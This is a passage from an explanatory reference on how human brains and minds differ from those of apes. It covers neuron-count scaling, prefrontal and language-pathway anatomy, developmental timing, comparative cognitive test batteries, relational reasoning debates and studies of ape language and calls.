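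The evidence for apes is even more limited. Collins, Turner and colleagues (2016), in *Cortical cell and neuron density estimates in one chimpanzee hemisphere*, sampled 742 places in half of one chimpanzee's cortex and estimated 3.7 billion neurons, or about 7.4 billion for both halves. Herculano-Houzel gives a similar figure, 6 to 7 billion, in Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016). The counting method seems sound, since Miller, Balaram and colleagues (2014), in *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number*, got similar results from three techniques, but they also had only one chimpanzee. The whole-brain figures for chimpanzees and gorillas are predictions from a scaling rule, so they can't be used as evidence for it.

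### A primate brain of the expected size

The rule relates the mass of a brain, M, to its number of neurons, N:

M = c × Nᵇ

Here c is a constant and b measures how fast mass rises as neurons are added. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, found that b is 1.056 in non-human primates and 1.55 in rodents. A tenfold increase in neurons therefore makes a primate brain about 11 times as heavy and a rodent brain about 35 times as heavy. The rodent brain gains more mass because its neurons get bigger as they become more numerous.

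We can estimate the number of neurons in a human brain from a monkey's brain. A capuchin's brain weighs 52 g and has 3.7 billion neurons. A human brain of 1,500 g is 28.8 times as heavy, so it should have 28.8^(1/1.056), or about 24, times as many neurons, which is 89 billion. The same calculation for rodents, starting from the capybara (a 75 g brain with 1.6 billion neurons), predicts only 11 billion neurons in a brain of human size. The line Herculano-Houzel fitted to all her primates predicts 93 billion for humans, and she and her colleagues counted 86 billion. She concluded that the human brain is a "linearly scaled-up primate brain".

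That conclusion holds up well for the total number of neurons. Even the low count from the five women is only about 13% below the number predicted from the capuchin for brains of their weight. But about 80% of human neurons are in the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain that makes up a tenth of its mass. The rule predicts 61 billion neurons in the cerebellum and 25 billion in the cortex, while the counts were 69 billion and 16 billion. The total fits partly because the excess in the cerebellum offsets the shortage in the cortex.

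A shortage of a third of the expected neurons in the cortex is large. Herculano-Houzel notes that the human cortex is also somewhat lighter than predicted, but a cortex of its actual weight should still have about 22 billion neurons. A comparison with chimpanzees also suggests a shortage. *Quantitative assessment of prefrontal cortex in humans relative to nonhuman primates* (Donahue, Glasser and colleagues, 2018) reports 512 cm³ of cortical grey matter, the tissue that contains the neurons' cell bodies, in humans and 134 cm³ in chimpanzees. Humans thus have 3.8 times the volume but about 2.3 times the neurons, which is about 1.7 times as much volume per neuron. If the 21 billion estimate is right, most of this discrepancy disappears, so any conclusion drawn from it is still tentative.

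Still, one would expect extra room given the shape of the cells. Lancaster reports that human neurons have longer and more branched dendrites, the projections that receive signals, than chimpanzee neurons in every cortical area compared. She also reports that the layers of the cortex are much the same in both species. Donahue and colleagues found that human cortex is barely thicker than chimpanzee cortex (2.7 mm against 2.6 mm) but has three times the surface area.

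The brain's earliest stem cells divide quickly, then change into radial glia, which divide more slowly. This change happens later in human organoids than in chimpanzee or gorilla organoids, so more founding cells form before the first neuron appears. A larger founding population produces proportionately more descendants, which may explain how humans develop more neurons than other great apes. Lancaster calculates that to make eight billion more cortical neurons than another great ape in the roughly 112 days available, the developing human brain must produce almost three million extra neurons an hour.

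People also have large brains for their bodies, about seven times the size expected for a mammal and three times that expected for a primate. Herculano-Houzel thinks this ratio of actual to expected size has received too much attention. Capuchins have a much higher ratio than gorillas, yet gorillas do better on cognitive tests. Compared with her own sample of primates, which did not include great apes, the human brain is within 10% of the size expected for the body. She suggests that gorillas and orangutans are the exceptions because their bodies outgrew their brains.

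Apes may not have had the energy for a larger brain. In her chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), Herculano-Houzel estimates that a billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day in any of the species examined. By that estimate, a human brain needs 516 kilocalories a day, about a quarter of the body's energy, and a chimpanzee's needs about 168. An ape that already spends much of its day eating raw plants would struggle to eat enough to supply the difference. She favours the idea that cooking provided the extra energy, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the neuron counts.

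### The prefrontal cortex

The strongest claims that the human brain has a new layout have concerned the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, which is important for planning and keeping a goal in mind. In the early twentieth century, the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann estimated that it makes up nearly 30% of the neocortex in humans and 17% in chimpanzees. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* still cites these figures.

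Gabi, Neves and colleagues (2016), in *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons*, found that the prefrontal region has the same share of cortical neurons in humans as in other primates, about 8%. They sliced one hemisphere from each of eight primate species and counted the cells in each slice. They concluded that the human prefrontal cortex is distinguished by its number of neurons, which follows from the size of the whole cortex.

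Their result depends on where the region begins. They measured everything in front of the forward bend of the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that joins the two hemispheres. This landmark is easy to find, but Donahue and colleagues argue that using it leaves out some prefrontal tissue, and leaves out more in humans. They scanned 60 people, 29 chimpanzees and 19 macaques, and also drew the border from maps of cell structure.

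| Prefrontal share of | Human | Chimpanzee | Macaque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey matter, using the landmark | 15% | 14% | 10% |
| Grey matter, using cell structure | 21% | 17% | 13% |
| White matter, using the landmark | 12% | 7% | 5% |

Even on the second row, most of the prefrontal enlargement comes from growth of the whole cortex. The human prefrontal cortex has 105 cm³ of grey matter and the chimpanzee's has 23 cm³. If the chimpanzee's had grown in proportion to the rest of the cortex, it would have reached 89 cm³. About four fifths of the difference therefore comes from a bigger cortex, and one fifth from a bigger prefrontal share. That last fifth depends heavily on where the chimpanzee prefrontal border is drawn. Donahue and colleagues had to take the border from an old atlas, with help from their scans, and moving it to include another 4 cm³ would make the two species' shares equal.

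The difference in white matter, which consists of long fibres, is harder to explain away because it appeared even with the same landmark in every species. Schoenemann, Sheehan and Glotzer had already found in *Prefrontal white matter volume is disproportionately larger in humans* (2005) that, across 46 scans of 11 species, the largest relative difference between humans and other primates was in prefrontal white matter. Gabi and colleagues found that human prefrontal white matter has about the expected volume for its number of cells, but they examined only one brain per species. Donahue and colleagues suggest several possible causes that can't be distinguished on a scan, including more fibres arriving from elsewhere, thicker fibres and more branching.

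Much of the remaining disagreement is about what to compare the prefrontal cortex with. It is 4.5 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees, while the primary visual cortex is only 1.9 times as large. But according to *A Brain for Speech*, a 2018 review, regions of the temporal and parietal lobes that combine information from several senses also expanded. So the evidence favours a general expansion of association cortex relative to sensory cortex, more than a special enlargement of the prefrontal cortex.

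The region may also have changed in finer ways. Semendeferi and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial organization of neurons*, found wider spacing between neurons at the very front of the human brain than in apes, which leaves more room for connections. But *Dendritic morphology of pyramidal neurons in the chimpanzee neocortex* reports that prefrontal neurons are more branched than those in sensory and motor areas in chimpanzees, as in humans and macaques, so this broad pattern predates the human lineage.

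### The pathway between the temporal and frontal lobes

The best evidence for a change in layout comes from a bundle of fibres called the arcuate fasciculus. It arches from the temporal lobe, above the ear, to the frontal lobe, and links areas that people need to understand and produce language. Other primates have counterparts of these areas.

Researchers trace these bundles with diffusion MRI, which measures how water moves in tissue. Water moves more easily along a fibre than across it, so software can follow the direction of easiest movement from point to point. In 2008 James Rilling and colleagues used this method on humans, chimpanzees and macaques. In humans, a large branch of the bundle reached into the middle and lower temporal lobe, a region involved in the meaning of words. In the other two species, that branch was much smaller or missing.

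A bigger temporal lobe might have produced the branch by stretching existing connections, without any rewiring. Nicole Eichert and colleagues tested this in 2020. They aligned the cortex of the three species by computer, stretching each region to match its counterpart, and predicted where the ape and monkey pathways would end up in a human brain. The prediction worked for several bundles but failed for the arcuate fasciculus, so its connections must have changed more than the growth of the cortex can explain.

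In 2025 Yannick Becker, Alfred Anwander and colleagues published high-resolution scans of brains from wild and captive chimpanzees that had died. They found that chimpanzees also have the connection to the middle temporal lobe, though it is weaker than in humans and was apparently too faint for older scans to detect. The last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees therefore probably had a version of it, as Darwin's view of mental powers would suggest for the underlying anatomy.

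Some of the difference may also come from use. In 2014 Michel Thiebaut de Schotten and colleagues found that part of the bundle differed between adults who had learned to read and adults who had not, in a way that suggests reading strengthens it. The human adults who are scanned have had decades of conversation and often schooling, and nobody can scan a person who was raised normally except for the absence of language.

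### The same kinds of cell

A new design might also involve new kinds of neuron. Anatomists have proposed several candidates but have since ruled out most of them. Von Economo neurons, which are large and spindle-shaped, once seemed unique to humans and great apes, but researchers later found them in other mammals. The "rosehip" neuron was described in human tissue in 2018, but Lancaster notes that the researchers had compared humans only with mice.

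Single-cell methods make the search more systematic. Researchers isolate nuclei from cortex, record which genes are active in each and group nuclei with similar patterns into cell types. In 2023 Nikolas Jorstad, Trygve Bakken and colleagues did this for one part of the temporal lobe in humans, chimpanzees, gorillas and two kinds of monkey. The apes and humans had nearly the same types in nearly the same proportions, and only a few hundred genes had a pattern of activity unique to humans. A 2022 comparison of prefrontal cortex found no type of neuron that only humans have. Most of these cell types are far older than apes. *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains*, a 2026 review, notes that primates share almost all the cell types found in mice.

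Old cell types can still change. In 2025 Alexander Starr and Hunter Fraser reported that the most common neurons in the upper cortical layers had changed their gene activity unusually fast on the human lineage, although common types generally change slowly, presumably because so much depends on them. Matching gene activity is also weak evidence of matching wiring, since two neurons of one type can connect to entirely different places. These comparisons make a human-only cell type unlikely, but a human-only circuit is still quite possible.

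### Slow development

Human brains also take longer to mature than ape brains. A young cortex makes far more synapses than it will keep, and experience affects which survive. In 2011 Zdravko Petanjek and colleagues counted the spines on prefrontal neurons from people who had died at different ages. Children had two to three times as many as adults, and the surplus kept shrinking through people's twenties.

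Synapse development takes longer in humans than in chimpanzees, but how much longer depends on the measurement. Xiling Liu, Philipp Khaitovich and colleagues reported in 2012 that the activity of synapse-related genes in the prefrontal cortex peaks at about five years of age in humans, and before age one in chimpanzees and macaques. In 2013, Serena Bianchi, Chet Sherwood and colleagues found that synapse density in chimpanzees peaks at three to five years, much later than in macaques and close to the human pattern. If they are right, most of the slowing happened before the human and chimpanzee lineages split. Both studies included few young chimpanzees, and gene activity is a less direct measure than synapse density, so the claim of a gap of four years or more needs better support.

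Humans and chimpanzees differ more clearly in the end of brain development. Myelin, a fatty insulator that coats nerve fibres, helps them carry signals faster but makes it harder for them to form new branches. Daniel Miller, Sherwood and colleagues found in 2012 that myelin in the chimpanzee cortex reaches adult levels at around sexual maturity, while in humans it continues to build up beyond the late teens. This could give humans roughly an extra decade in which learning can reshape the cortex relatively easily.

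Lancaster points out that maturing slowly is different from staying young. Human neurons do become fully adult, and they may end up more elaborate because they take longer. At least part of the delay is built into the cells, since neurons grown in a dish also mature slowly. But big-brained mammals tend to grow up slowly, so some of the delay may result from having a larger brain.

### How more neurons can make a different brain

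Growth alone changes how a brain is connected. If each cortical neuron stayed directly connected to the same share of the others as the cortex grew, the wiring would soon fill the skull. Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues found that the number of neurons sending fibres into the white matter rises only as N^0.841, where N is the number of cortical neurons. With 2.3 times as many cortical neurons, the share with long-distance fibres should fall by about 12%. A larger cortex is therefore more locally connected, with more regions that process much of their information internally, even if its genes specify nothing new.

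Chemical signals and input from the senses fix the position and wiring of the sensory areas early in development. Randy Buckner and Fenna Krienen proposed in 2013 that the growth of the cortex also left the areas in between farther from the sensory areas, and that neurons in these in-between areas became freer to connect with one another. This hypothesis would explain why association cortex grew most, and how neurons of old types could form circuits that no small brain has room for. The arcuate fasciculus suggests that selection also altered some connections directly. The human brain is therefore partly a larger ape brain and partly a different one, but the measurements don't yet show how much the growth and the redesign each contributed to human ability.

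The step from ape to human would look ordinary if judged by neuron counts alone. Herculano-Houzel notes that a gorilla has about three times as many neurons as a baboon, and a human about three times as many as a gorilla. She suggests that ability could rise faster than the number of neurons, because neurons work in combination, or could jump once the number passes some threshold. Either explanation would be consistent with the large gap in accomplishment between apes and humans, as would a modest gain from the extra neurons combined with a large gain from rewiring or culture.

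Comparisons across species can't easily show whether human intelligence comes from a larger ape brain or a different one. Among non-human primates, overall brain size predicts performance on cognitive tests better than brain size relative to the body does. But primates with bigger brains also tend to have bigger bodies and longer lives, and related species resemble each other by descent, so they aren't independent tests. Estimates of neuron numbers in whales also conflict. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (2025) cites an estimate, based on counts from microscope slices, of more than 37 billion neurons in a pilot whale's cortex, over twice the human figure. It contrasts this with a prediction of about 3 billion, based on nuclei counted in the whales' hoofed relatives. If the larger number is right, the number of cortical neurons can't be what sets humans apart.

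Among humans, brain size only weakly predicts intelligence. In 2019, Gideon Nave and colleagues compared brain volume with scores on a reasoning test in more than 13,000 British adults and found a correlation of 0.19, which accounts for about 4% of the variation. A person's brain volume may also be a poor guide to how many neurons they have. Of the five women's brains that Goriely discusses, the lightest, at 1,014 g, had 72 billion neurons, and the heaviest, at 1,403 g, had 63 billion.

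Average human and chimpanzee brain volumes differ by seven or eight human standard deviations. Extending Nave's correlation that far would predict that a person with a chimpanzee-sized brain scores only about 20 IQ points below average. A linear extrapolation over such a distance is unreliable, and people whose brains stay that small usually have severe disabilities. But the anthropologist Ralph Holloway pointed out in the 1960s that some of them, with brains no bigger than a gorilla's, learn to talk.

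## Tests of individual apes and children: memory, reasoning and language

Brain size is a poor guide to mental ability, so psychologists study ability more directly by giving apes and children the same problems. Young children do far better than chimpanzees on some problems and no better on others. Researchers disagree about what the apes' failures have in common.

### One set of tests for apes and toddlers

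Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half to test two explanations of human intelligence. If people are more intelligent in general, children should beat apes by about the same margin on every kind of problem. If people instead evolved special skills for learning from one another, children should lead on social problems first and on other problems later, once they have learned from adults.

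The chimpanzees lived in sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo and were ten years old on average. The orangutans lived at a care centre in Indonesia and averaged six. None of the participants had seen the tests before. Each worked with one human tester for three to five hours over several days. In a typical task the tester hid a reward in one of two or three places, and the participant chose a place by poking a finger through a hole in a window.

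| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering where a reward is | 91% | 95% | 85% |
| Tracking a reward that moves out of sight | 79% | 64% | 60% |
| Tracking a reward after a rotation | 55% | 56% | 46% |
| Tracking a reward after the containers change places | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Choosing the larger amount | 71% | 66% | 64% |
| Choosing the larger amount after an addition | 64% | 69% | 61% |
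| Finding a hidden reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Finding a hidden reward from the shape it makes | 83% | 68% | 64% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Telling a working tool from a useless one | 71% | 61% | 63% |
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Using the tester's hints to find a reward | 84% | 63% | 65% |
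| Gesturing to obtain a reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |
| Gesturing to suit where the tester is attending | 59% | 34% | 26% |
| Following someone's gaze | 45% | 22% | 17% |
| Working out what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |

Herrmann and colleagues took this as strong support for the second explanation, but they also allowed for another reading. The children did better on three of the four causal tasks, including the two in which a hidden object makes a noise or a bulge. A general grasp of hidden causes, including other people's thoughts, might therefore be what distinguishes people.

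Some of these percentages depend on very few trials. Copying makes up a third of the social score but had only three trials, and it accounts for about two thirds of the children's lead. Without it, the children would have scored 68% and the chimpanzees 49%. The tie on physical tasks also depends partly on the stick task, which had a single trial. Without that task, the children lead by 73% to 67%. Guessing also raises low scores on nearly all the physical tasks but on only a third of the social ones, which makes physical differences look smaller than they are.

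Later studies of other species also cast doubt on the tie. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* reports that ten more primate species have taken all or part of the battery. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, baboons and macaques did about as well as apes, and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. According to *Recent developments in parrot cognition*, four parrot species often did no better than chance, yet matched chimpanzees on the social tasks. If the battery barely separates chimpanzees from macaques, equal scores for chimpanzees and children are weak evidence of equal ability.

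### Human testers, sanctuary apes and the age of the children

The psychologist Allen Gardner, who helped raise chimpanzees in homelike conditions and taught them signs, objected in a commentary on Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli's *Darwin's mistake* that all the testers were human. He pointed out that they sat in full view and could have hinted at the answers without knowing it. He recalled Basso, a chimpanzee at the Frankfurt zoo who seemed to do arithmetic until a psychologist found in 1917 that she picked whichever card her trainer was looking at.

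Unintended hints from the testers don't easily explain why chimpanzees kept up with children on the physical tasks, since the same people also gave the social tests. But the social tasks measure how well a participant reads a human, and only the children were tested with their own species. Herrmann and colleagues replied that earlier studies had found no sign that apes do better on these tasks with another ape. They added that the children were shyer than the apes, and that bolder apes scored no higher on the social tasks. Nervousness is therefore an unlikely explanation for the apes' lower social scores, but the children's advantage of reading their own species is harder to dismiss.

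The apes had also been raised differently from the children. In 2011 Jamie Russell and colleagues gave similar tests to apes that people had raised with constant company and communication. These apes did better than apes raised in ordinary zoo or laboratory conditions, especially at communicating, and scored close to the children in the 2007 study. Such apes are few and unusual, but the result suggests that a large part of the social gap came from rearing.

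The children's age affects the comparison in the opposite direction. Herrmann and colleagues chose two-and-a-half-year-olds because they have had no schooling, but many human abilities have hardly begun to develop at that age. In 2014 Victoria Wobber and colleagues compared children with chimpanzees and bonobos between the ages of two and four. At two, the children and apes scored alike on physical problems. By four, the children were ahead on those as well and had widened their lead on social ones, while the apes' physical scores had stayed at the two-year-old level. The tie in the 2007 study therefore came just before the children would have pulled ahead. This fits the idea that social learning comes first, but it fits equally well with the idea that the human brain takes longer to develop and ends up more capable.

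### A chimpanzee's memory for numerals

In one well-known test, a chimpanzee seemed to do better than people. Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported in 2007 on Ayumu, a young chimpanzee at Kyoto University who had learned the order of the numerals 1 to 9. Five numerals appeared on a touchscreen, then white squares covered them, and Ayumu had to touch the squares in numerical order. When the numerals stayed up for 650 milliseconds, he and university students were both right about 80% of the time. At 210 milliseconds, too short for the eyes to move around the screen, Ayumu was still right about 80% of the time, while the students were right about 40% of the time.

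However, Ayumu had practised for years, unlike the students. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns gave two people extensive practice at the same task, and both matched his accuracy at 210 milliseconds. The following year, Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson also found that practice removed the chimpanzee's advantage. Ayumu's score also did not show what chimpanzees in general can do. His mother, Ai, had much more experience with numerals, but her accuracy fell as the display time got shorter, like the students'.

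There is no good evidence that chimpanzees remember brief displays better than people do. Still, a chimpanzee's ability to remember five positions and their order after seeing them for a fifth of a second is striking, and any theory that people have better memory of every kind has to explain it.

### Relations and appearances

Penn and colleagues argued in 2008 that the failures of other animals have a common cause. In their view, many species are good at learning how things look and which things tend to go together, but only people can think about and compare the relations between things.

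They describe the human ability with an idea from early computer science, the physical symbol system, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed in the 1970s. Such a system stores thoughts as separate symbols and combines the symbols by rules that work whatever they stand for. In the thought that John loves Mary, for example, it keeps the roles of lover and loved separate from the people who fill them, so it can swap the two people to form the thought that Mary loves John. It can also apply general rules, such as that if a is greater than b and b is greater than c, then a is greater than c, whether it is comparing heights, ages or anything else that can be ordered.

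Penn and colleagues think the human brain comes much closer to being this kind of system than any other brain does, though it isn't exactly one. They credit animals with considerable abilities. For example, a monkey that can represent one animal as dominating another can presumably also represent the reverse. But on their account, the monkey can't see what dominance has in common with a very different relation, because it never separates the roles from the particular animals and their appearance.

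The usual test is relational matching. The subject sees a sample pair of identical objects, AA, and has to choose another identical pair, BB, over a mixed pair, CD. If the sample is a mixed pair, EF, the right choice is GH, not JJ. No object in the right answer appears in the sample, so success seems to require judging that both pairs have the same relation.

Penn and colleagues object that an animal could pass by choosing whichever display looks about as varied as the sample. A standard measure of variety is entropy:

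H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of items of type i. Sixteen identical pictures have an entropy of 0, and sixteen different ones have an entropy of 4. Two different pictures have an entropy of only 1, which is harder to tell from 0. An animal that relies on variety should therefore do well with large displays and badly with pairs.

Joël Fagot and colleagues had found roughly this in 2001. Two baboons and two people learned to match displays of 16 pictures. When the researchers cut the samples to two pictures, the people responded as before. The baboons still did well when the two pictures were the same but fell to chance when they were different. Most people treat any difference as "different", while pigeons and baboons behave as though sameness were a matter of degree. Animals also transfer training poorly. Baboons that had learned to judge whether objects looked the same, and had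 separately learned to sort food from non-food, needed another 14,576 trials on average to judge whether two objects belonged to the same category, food or non-food.

The best evidence that an ape can reason by analogy came from one chimpanzee, Sarah. In 1981 her trainers reported that she could judge that a padlock is to a key as a tin can is to a can opener. Nobody has repeated that result. In later tests with geometric figures, researchers found that Sarah counted how many features changed within each pair and ignored which ones, so she treated a change of colour and shape as equivalent to a change of size and shading.

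Chimpanzees have also used scale models to find hidden objects. In experiments by Valerie Kuhlmeier and Sarah Boysen, chimpanzees watched someone hide a miniature drink can in a model of a room and then looked for the real can in the room itself. Most succeeded when the hiding places looked different from one another. When the places looked identical and differed only in position, two of seven did better than chance. The positions never changed between experiments, so those two may simply have learned which spot in the model matched which spot in the room. Children succeed with distinctive hiding places at about age three and with identical ones at about five.

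### Why not language or culture?

Penn and colleagues dispute the view, held by many scholars, that language explains all this. They cite people who reason well without it. One man with brain damage could no longer produce or understand sentences and had lost words such as "belief" and "want", yet he managed the family finances and passed tests of causal reasoning and of understanding other minds. Deaf children whose parents don't sign invent their own gesture systems. Conversely, some patients with frontal-lobe dementia lose the ability to combine relations while their language stays largely normal.

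Penn and colleagues also point out that decades of teaching symbols to animals have not produced an animal that reasons like a person. If language rewires the mind, we need to explain why it rewires only human minds. They make a similar argument about culture. Michael Tomasello and Hannes Rakoczy had suggested that a child who grew up alone on a desert island would have mental skills not very different from an ape's. Penn and colleagues think this reverses cause and effect, because children already need relational ability to absorb a language or a culture.

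These arguments show that language and culture are not enough by themselves to produce relational thought, but they leave open whether it could develop without them. The man with brain damage had spoken normally for decades before his injury, and the deaf children grew up in human households. Penn and colleagues accept this, and claim that people are born with a potential that language and upbringing then bring out.

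### Critics and the authors' answer

Dedre Gentner and Stella Christie agreed that relational ability is what makes people exceptional but attributed much more of it to language. In an experiment with five chimpanzees, the four with earlier training in symbols passed a relational matching test using pairs, and the fifth did not. Three-year-old children choose at random on the same kind of test but do much better if an adult names the relation, even with a made-up word. Deaf children in Turkey who had no conventional language did worse than hearing children on a test of matching positions between two sets of shelves. Gentner and Christie thought the difference between humans and other apes is modest at birth and grows large through learning.

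Penn and colleagues replied that apes could still use variety to match pairs, since a pair of identical items has a variety of 0 and a pair of different items has a variety of 1. Symbol training, they added, may only have taught the chimpanzees to notice small differences. They noted elsewhere that three orangutans and a gorilla had passed a version with pairs without any symbol training. That supports their case against language as the explanation, but it doesn't make the test any better. If relational matching can't show that an ape understands relations, then an ape's failure or slow progress on it is also weak evidence.

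Young children complicate the argument for both sides. Elizabeth Hallinan and Kuhlmeier remarked that if psychologists had tested only children under two, there would be no case for a break between human and animal minds. Children then acquire the missing abilities gradually, and nobody calls a five-year-old's mind discontinuous with a three-year-old's. The reply was that only human children follow this path, whatever their starting point. That is true, but it means the difference lies in how a mind develops, which makes it harder to picture a single switch from an ape's kind of thought to a human kind.

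Other critics complained that no experiment could prove the theory wrong, so its proponents proposed several that could. One uses Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the solver completes a grid of patterns. They predicted that many animals could solve puzzles that involve no relations, that some might solve those with one relation, and that none would solve those that require combining two. These puzzles are a much better test than relational matching because the solver can't find the answer by judging the overall variety of the items.

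They also softened their claim of "discontinuity", writing that they meant only a large gap between living species, which exists partly because the intermediate forms are extinct. They ended by saying that "Darwin's Triumph" would have been a better title. In the terms set out at the start of this reference, they were defending a difference in kind that arose gradually.

### What apes and crows have done since

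In 2011 Joël Fagot and Roger Thompson trained 29 baboons on relational matching with pairs. Six learned the task after thousands of trials and applied it to new shapes. In 2015 Anna Smirnova and colleagues, including Edward Wasserman, one of the critics in 2008, first taught two hooded crows to match pictures by colour, shape or number. The crows then passed relational matching with pairs without any training in it, choosing correctly more than three quarters of the time. The baboons' slow progress suggests that they gradually learned a rule for one task. The crows' success is harder to explain that way because it was immediate, though they could still have been responding to how varied the items in each pair were.

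Evidence about whether apes understand other minds has changed more. Penn and colleagues held that no animal has any notion of what another believes. In 2016 Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues showed apes films in which a man watched a figure in a gorilla-like suit hide, then left. The figure moved while he was gone. When the man came back, eye-tracking cameras recorded where the apes looked first. Of the apes that looked at either hiding place, about 70% looked first at the one where the man would wrongly expect to find the figure.

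An ape could do this by knowing that people search where they last saw something, without any idea of belief. Kano and colleagues tested that possibility in 2019 with new films in which the man stood behind a screen that looked solid from a distance. Some apes had already handled a similar screen and learned that they could see through it, while others had handled one that was truly solid. Only the apes that had handled the solid screen expected the man to be mistaken. Both groups watched the same films, so they must have used their own experience with the screen to judge what he could see. This is good evidence that apes use more than a rule about visible behaviour. A four-year-old can do more, by saying where the man will look and why. Several laboratories have also failed to repeat similar eye-tracking results with toddlers, so the method may be less reliable than it seemed.

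In 2025 Hanna Schleihauf, Jan Engelmann and colleagues reported that chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary change their minds for good reasons. Each chimpanzee got a clue that food was in one of two boxes and chose a box, then got a clue pointing to the other box and could choose again. Chimpanzees usually switched if the second clue was stronger, for example if they had heard a rattle in the first box and then saw food in the second. They usually kept to their first choice if the second clue was weaker. They also took account of evidence that undermined an earlier clue, for example when they learned that a stone had made the rattle. Weighing one piece of evidence against another looks like a comparison of relations, although a chimpanzee might do much of it by keeping track of how likely each box is to contain food.

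In 2026, Amalia Bastos and Krupenye published a study of pretence in Kanzi, a bonobo who had grown up among people and used printed symbols. An experimenter pretended to pour juice into two empty cups, pretended to empty one, and asked where the juice was. Kanzi pointed to the cup with the imaginary juice in about two thirds of the trials. When he could choose between real and imaginary juice, he usually took the real juice, so he had not simply mistaken the imaginary juice for real. The study shows what a bonobo's brain can support, but Kanzi was a single animal with an extraordinary upbringing, so it doesn't show what bonobos do in the wild.

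Tests of geometry have given less clear results. In 2021 Mathias Sablé-Meyer, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues showed people six four-sided shapes, one of which differed from the rest. People found the odd one much more easily when the others were regular, as squares are, than when they had no equal sides or right angles. This was true of French adults, kindergarten children and Himba adults in Namibia with little schooling. Baboons learned the task but did no better with regular shapes. Dehaene's group proposed that only people represent shapes in a kind of mental code in which a square has a short description. In 2025 Philipp Schmidbauer, Madita Hahn and Andreas Nieder reported that two carrion crows also did better with regular shapes. If the result holds in more birds, sensitivity to regular shapes is not unique to people, although crows may detect regularity in a different way.

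### Language in numbers

Researchers have taught several apes to use signs or symbols, with similar results. In the 1970s, Herbert Terrace's team raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky and taught him about 125 signs in under four years. His utterances averaged between 1.1 and 1.6 signs throughout, while a child's grow from about that length at age two to several words at four. When Terrace studied the videotapes, he found that Nim seldom signed without prompting and often copied what his teacher had just signed.

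Kanzi was better at understanding language than at producing it. In 1993 Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues gave him 660 new spoken requests, many of them odd enough that he couldn't have guessed the meaning from habit. He carried out 72% correctly, compared with 66% for a two-year-old girl. He had picked up his first symbols as an infant by watching people teach his adoptive mother. When he used symbols himself, about nine in ten of his utterances were a single symbol.

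*Why language really is not a communication system* puts the vocabulary of trained animals at around 300 words. It gives children the same number at three, 6,000 at six and about 200,000 at eighteen. The figures for ages three and eighteen are doubtful. Most three-year-olds know more than 300 words, and a 2016 study by Marc Brysbaert and colleagues estimated that a 20-year-old American knows about 42,000, not counting inflected forms and names. Even if those two figures are wrong, children learn words much faster than trained animals do. Going from 300 words to 6,000 in three years takes about five new words a day, whereas the chimpanzee Nim averaged about one new sign every ten days.

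Gardner disputed that apes reach a ceiling in learning language. He reported that the vocabulary and phrases of chimpanzees raised like children grew for five years without levelling off, though more slowly than a child's. But according to Penn and colleagues, no trained animal has clearly mastered grammatical categories, words such as "of" and "the", or phrases inside phrases.

Wild apes do more with their own calls than earlier research had shown. In 2025 Mélissa Berthet, Martin Surbeck and Simon Townsend analysed 700 recordings of wild bonobos, noting about 300 features of the situation for each, such as what the caller was doing and what happened next. They used these features to estimate what each call means, then tested whether the meaning of a pair of calls depended on the meanings of the two calls. They found four kinds of pair for which it did. In three of these, one call seemed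 to modify the other, as "bad" modifies "dancer" in "bad dancer", which means someone who dances badly, not a bad person who dances.

In the same year, Cédric Girard-Buttoz, Catherine Crockford and colleagues studied more than 4,000 recordings of 53 chimpanzees in the Taï forest of Ivory Coast. They found that chimpanzees combine calls in several ways. Some add the two calls' meanings together, and others produce a new meaning. Combining two meaningful units is therefore not unique to people, and the last common ancestor may well have done it. Neither team found a pair that served as part of a larger combination, as "red boat" can in a sentence. Researchers also have to infer the calls' meanings from context, which is less precise than asking a speaker.

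### One missing capacity, or more capacity throughout

Some theories of what apes lack name a single ability. For Penn and colleagues, it is reasoning about relations between relations. Their theory predicts that animals will fail any problem that can't be solved from appearances, whether it concerns tools, maps, kinship or other minds. It explains well why so many different human skills seem to go together. The false-belief experiments count against its strictest form, and the crow experiments weaken it somewhat. The central prediction still stands, because none of the newer experiments required an animal to combine two relations, as the harder matrix puzzles do.

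The second candidate is recursion, the ability to put a phrase inside another phrase of the same kind, as Merge would do. Marc Hauser, Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch proposed in 2002 that it might be the only part of language unique to people. If so, no other animal should learn nested patterns. Stephen Ferrigno, Jessica Cantlon, Steven Piantadosi and colleagues tested this in 2020 by having subjects arrange brackets in nested order, like { ( ) }. Two of three monkeys applied the pattern to new brackets after extra training, and in 2022 Nieder's group got crows to do the same. These results don't prove recursion in the full sense, because a subject can order a short list of brackets by learning which symbol usually follows which. Recursion also explains little about why chimpanzees are poor at copying or at finding a can by its position in a room.

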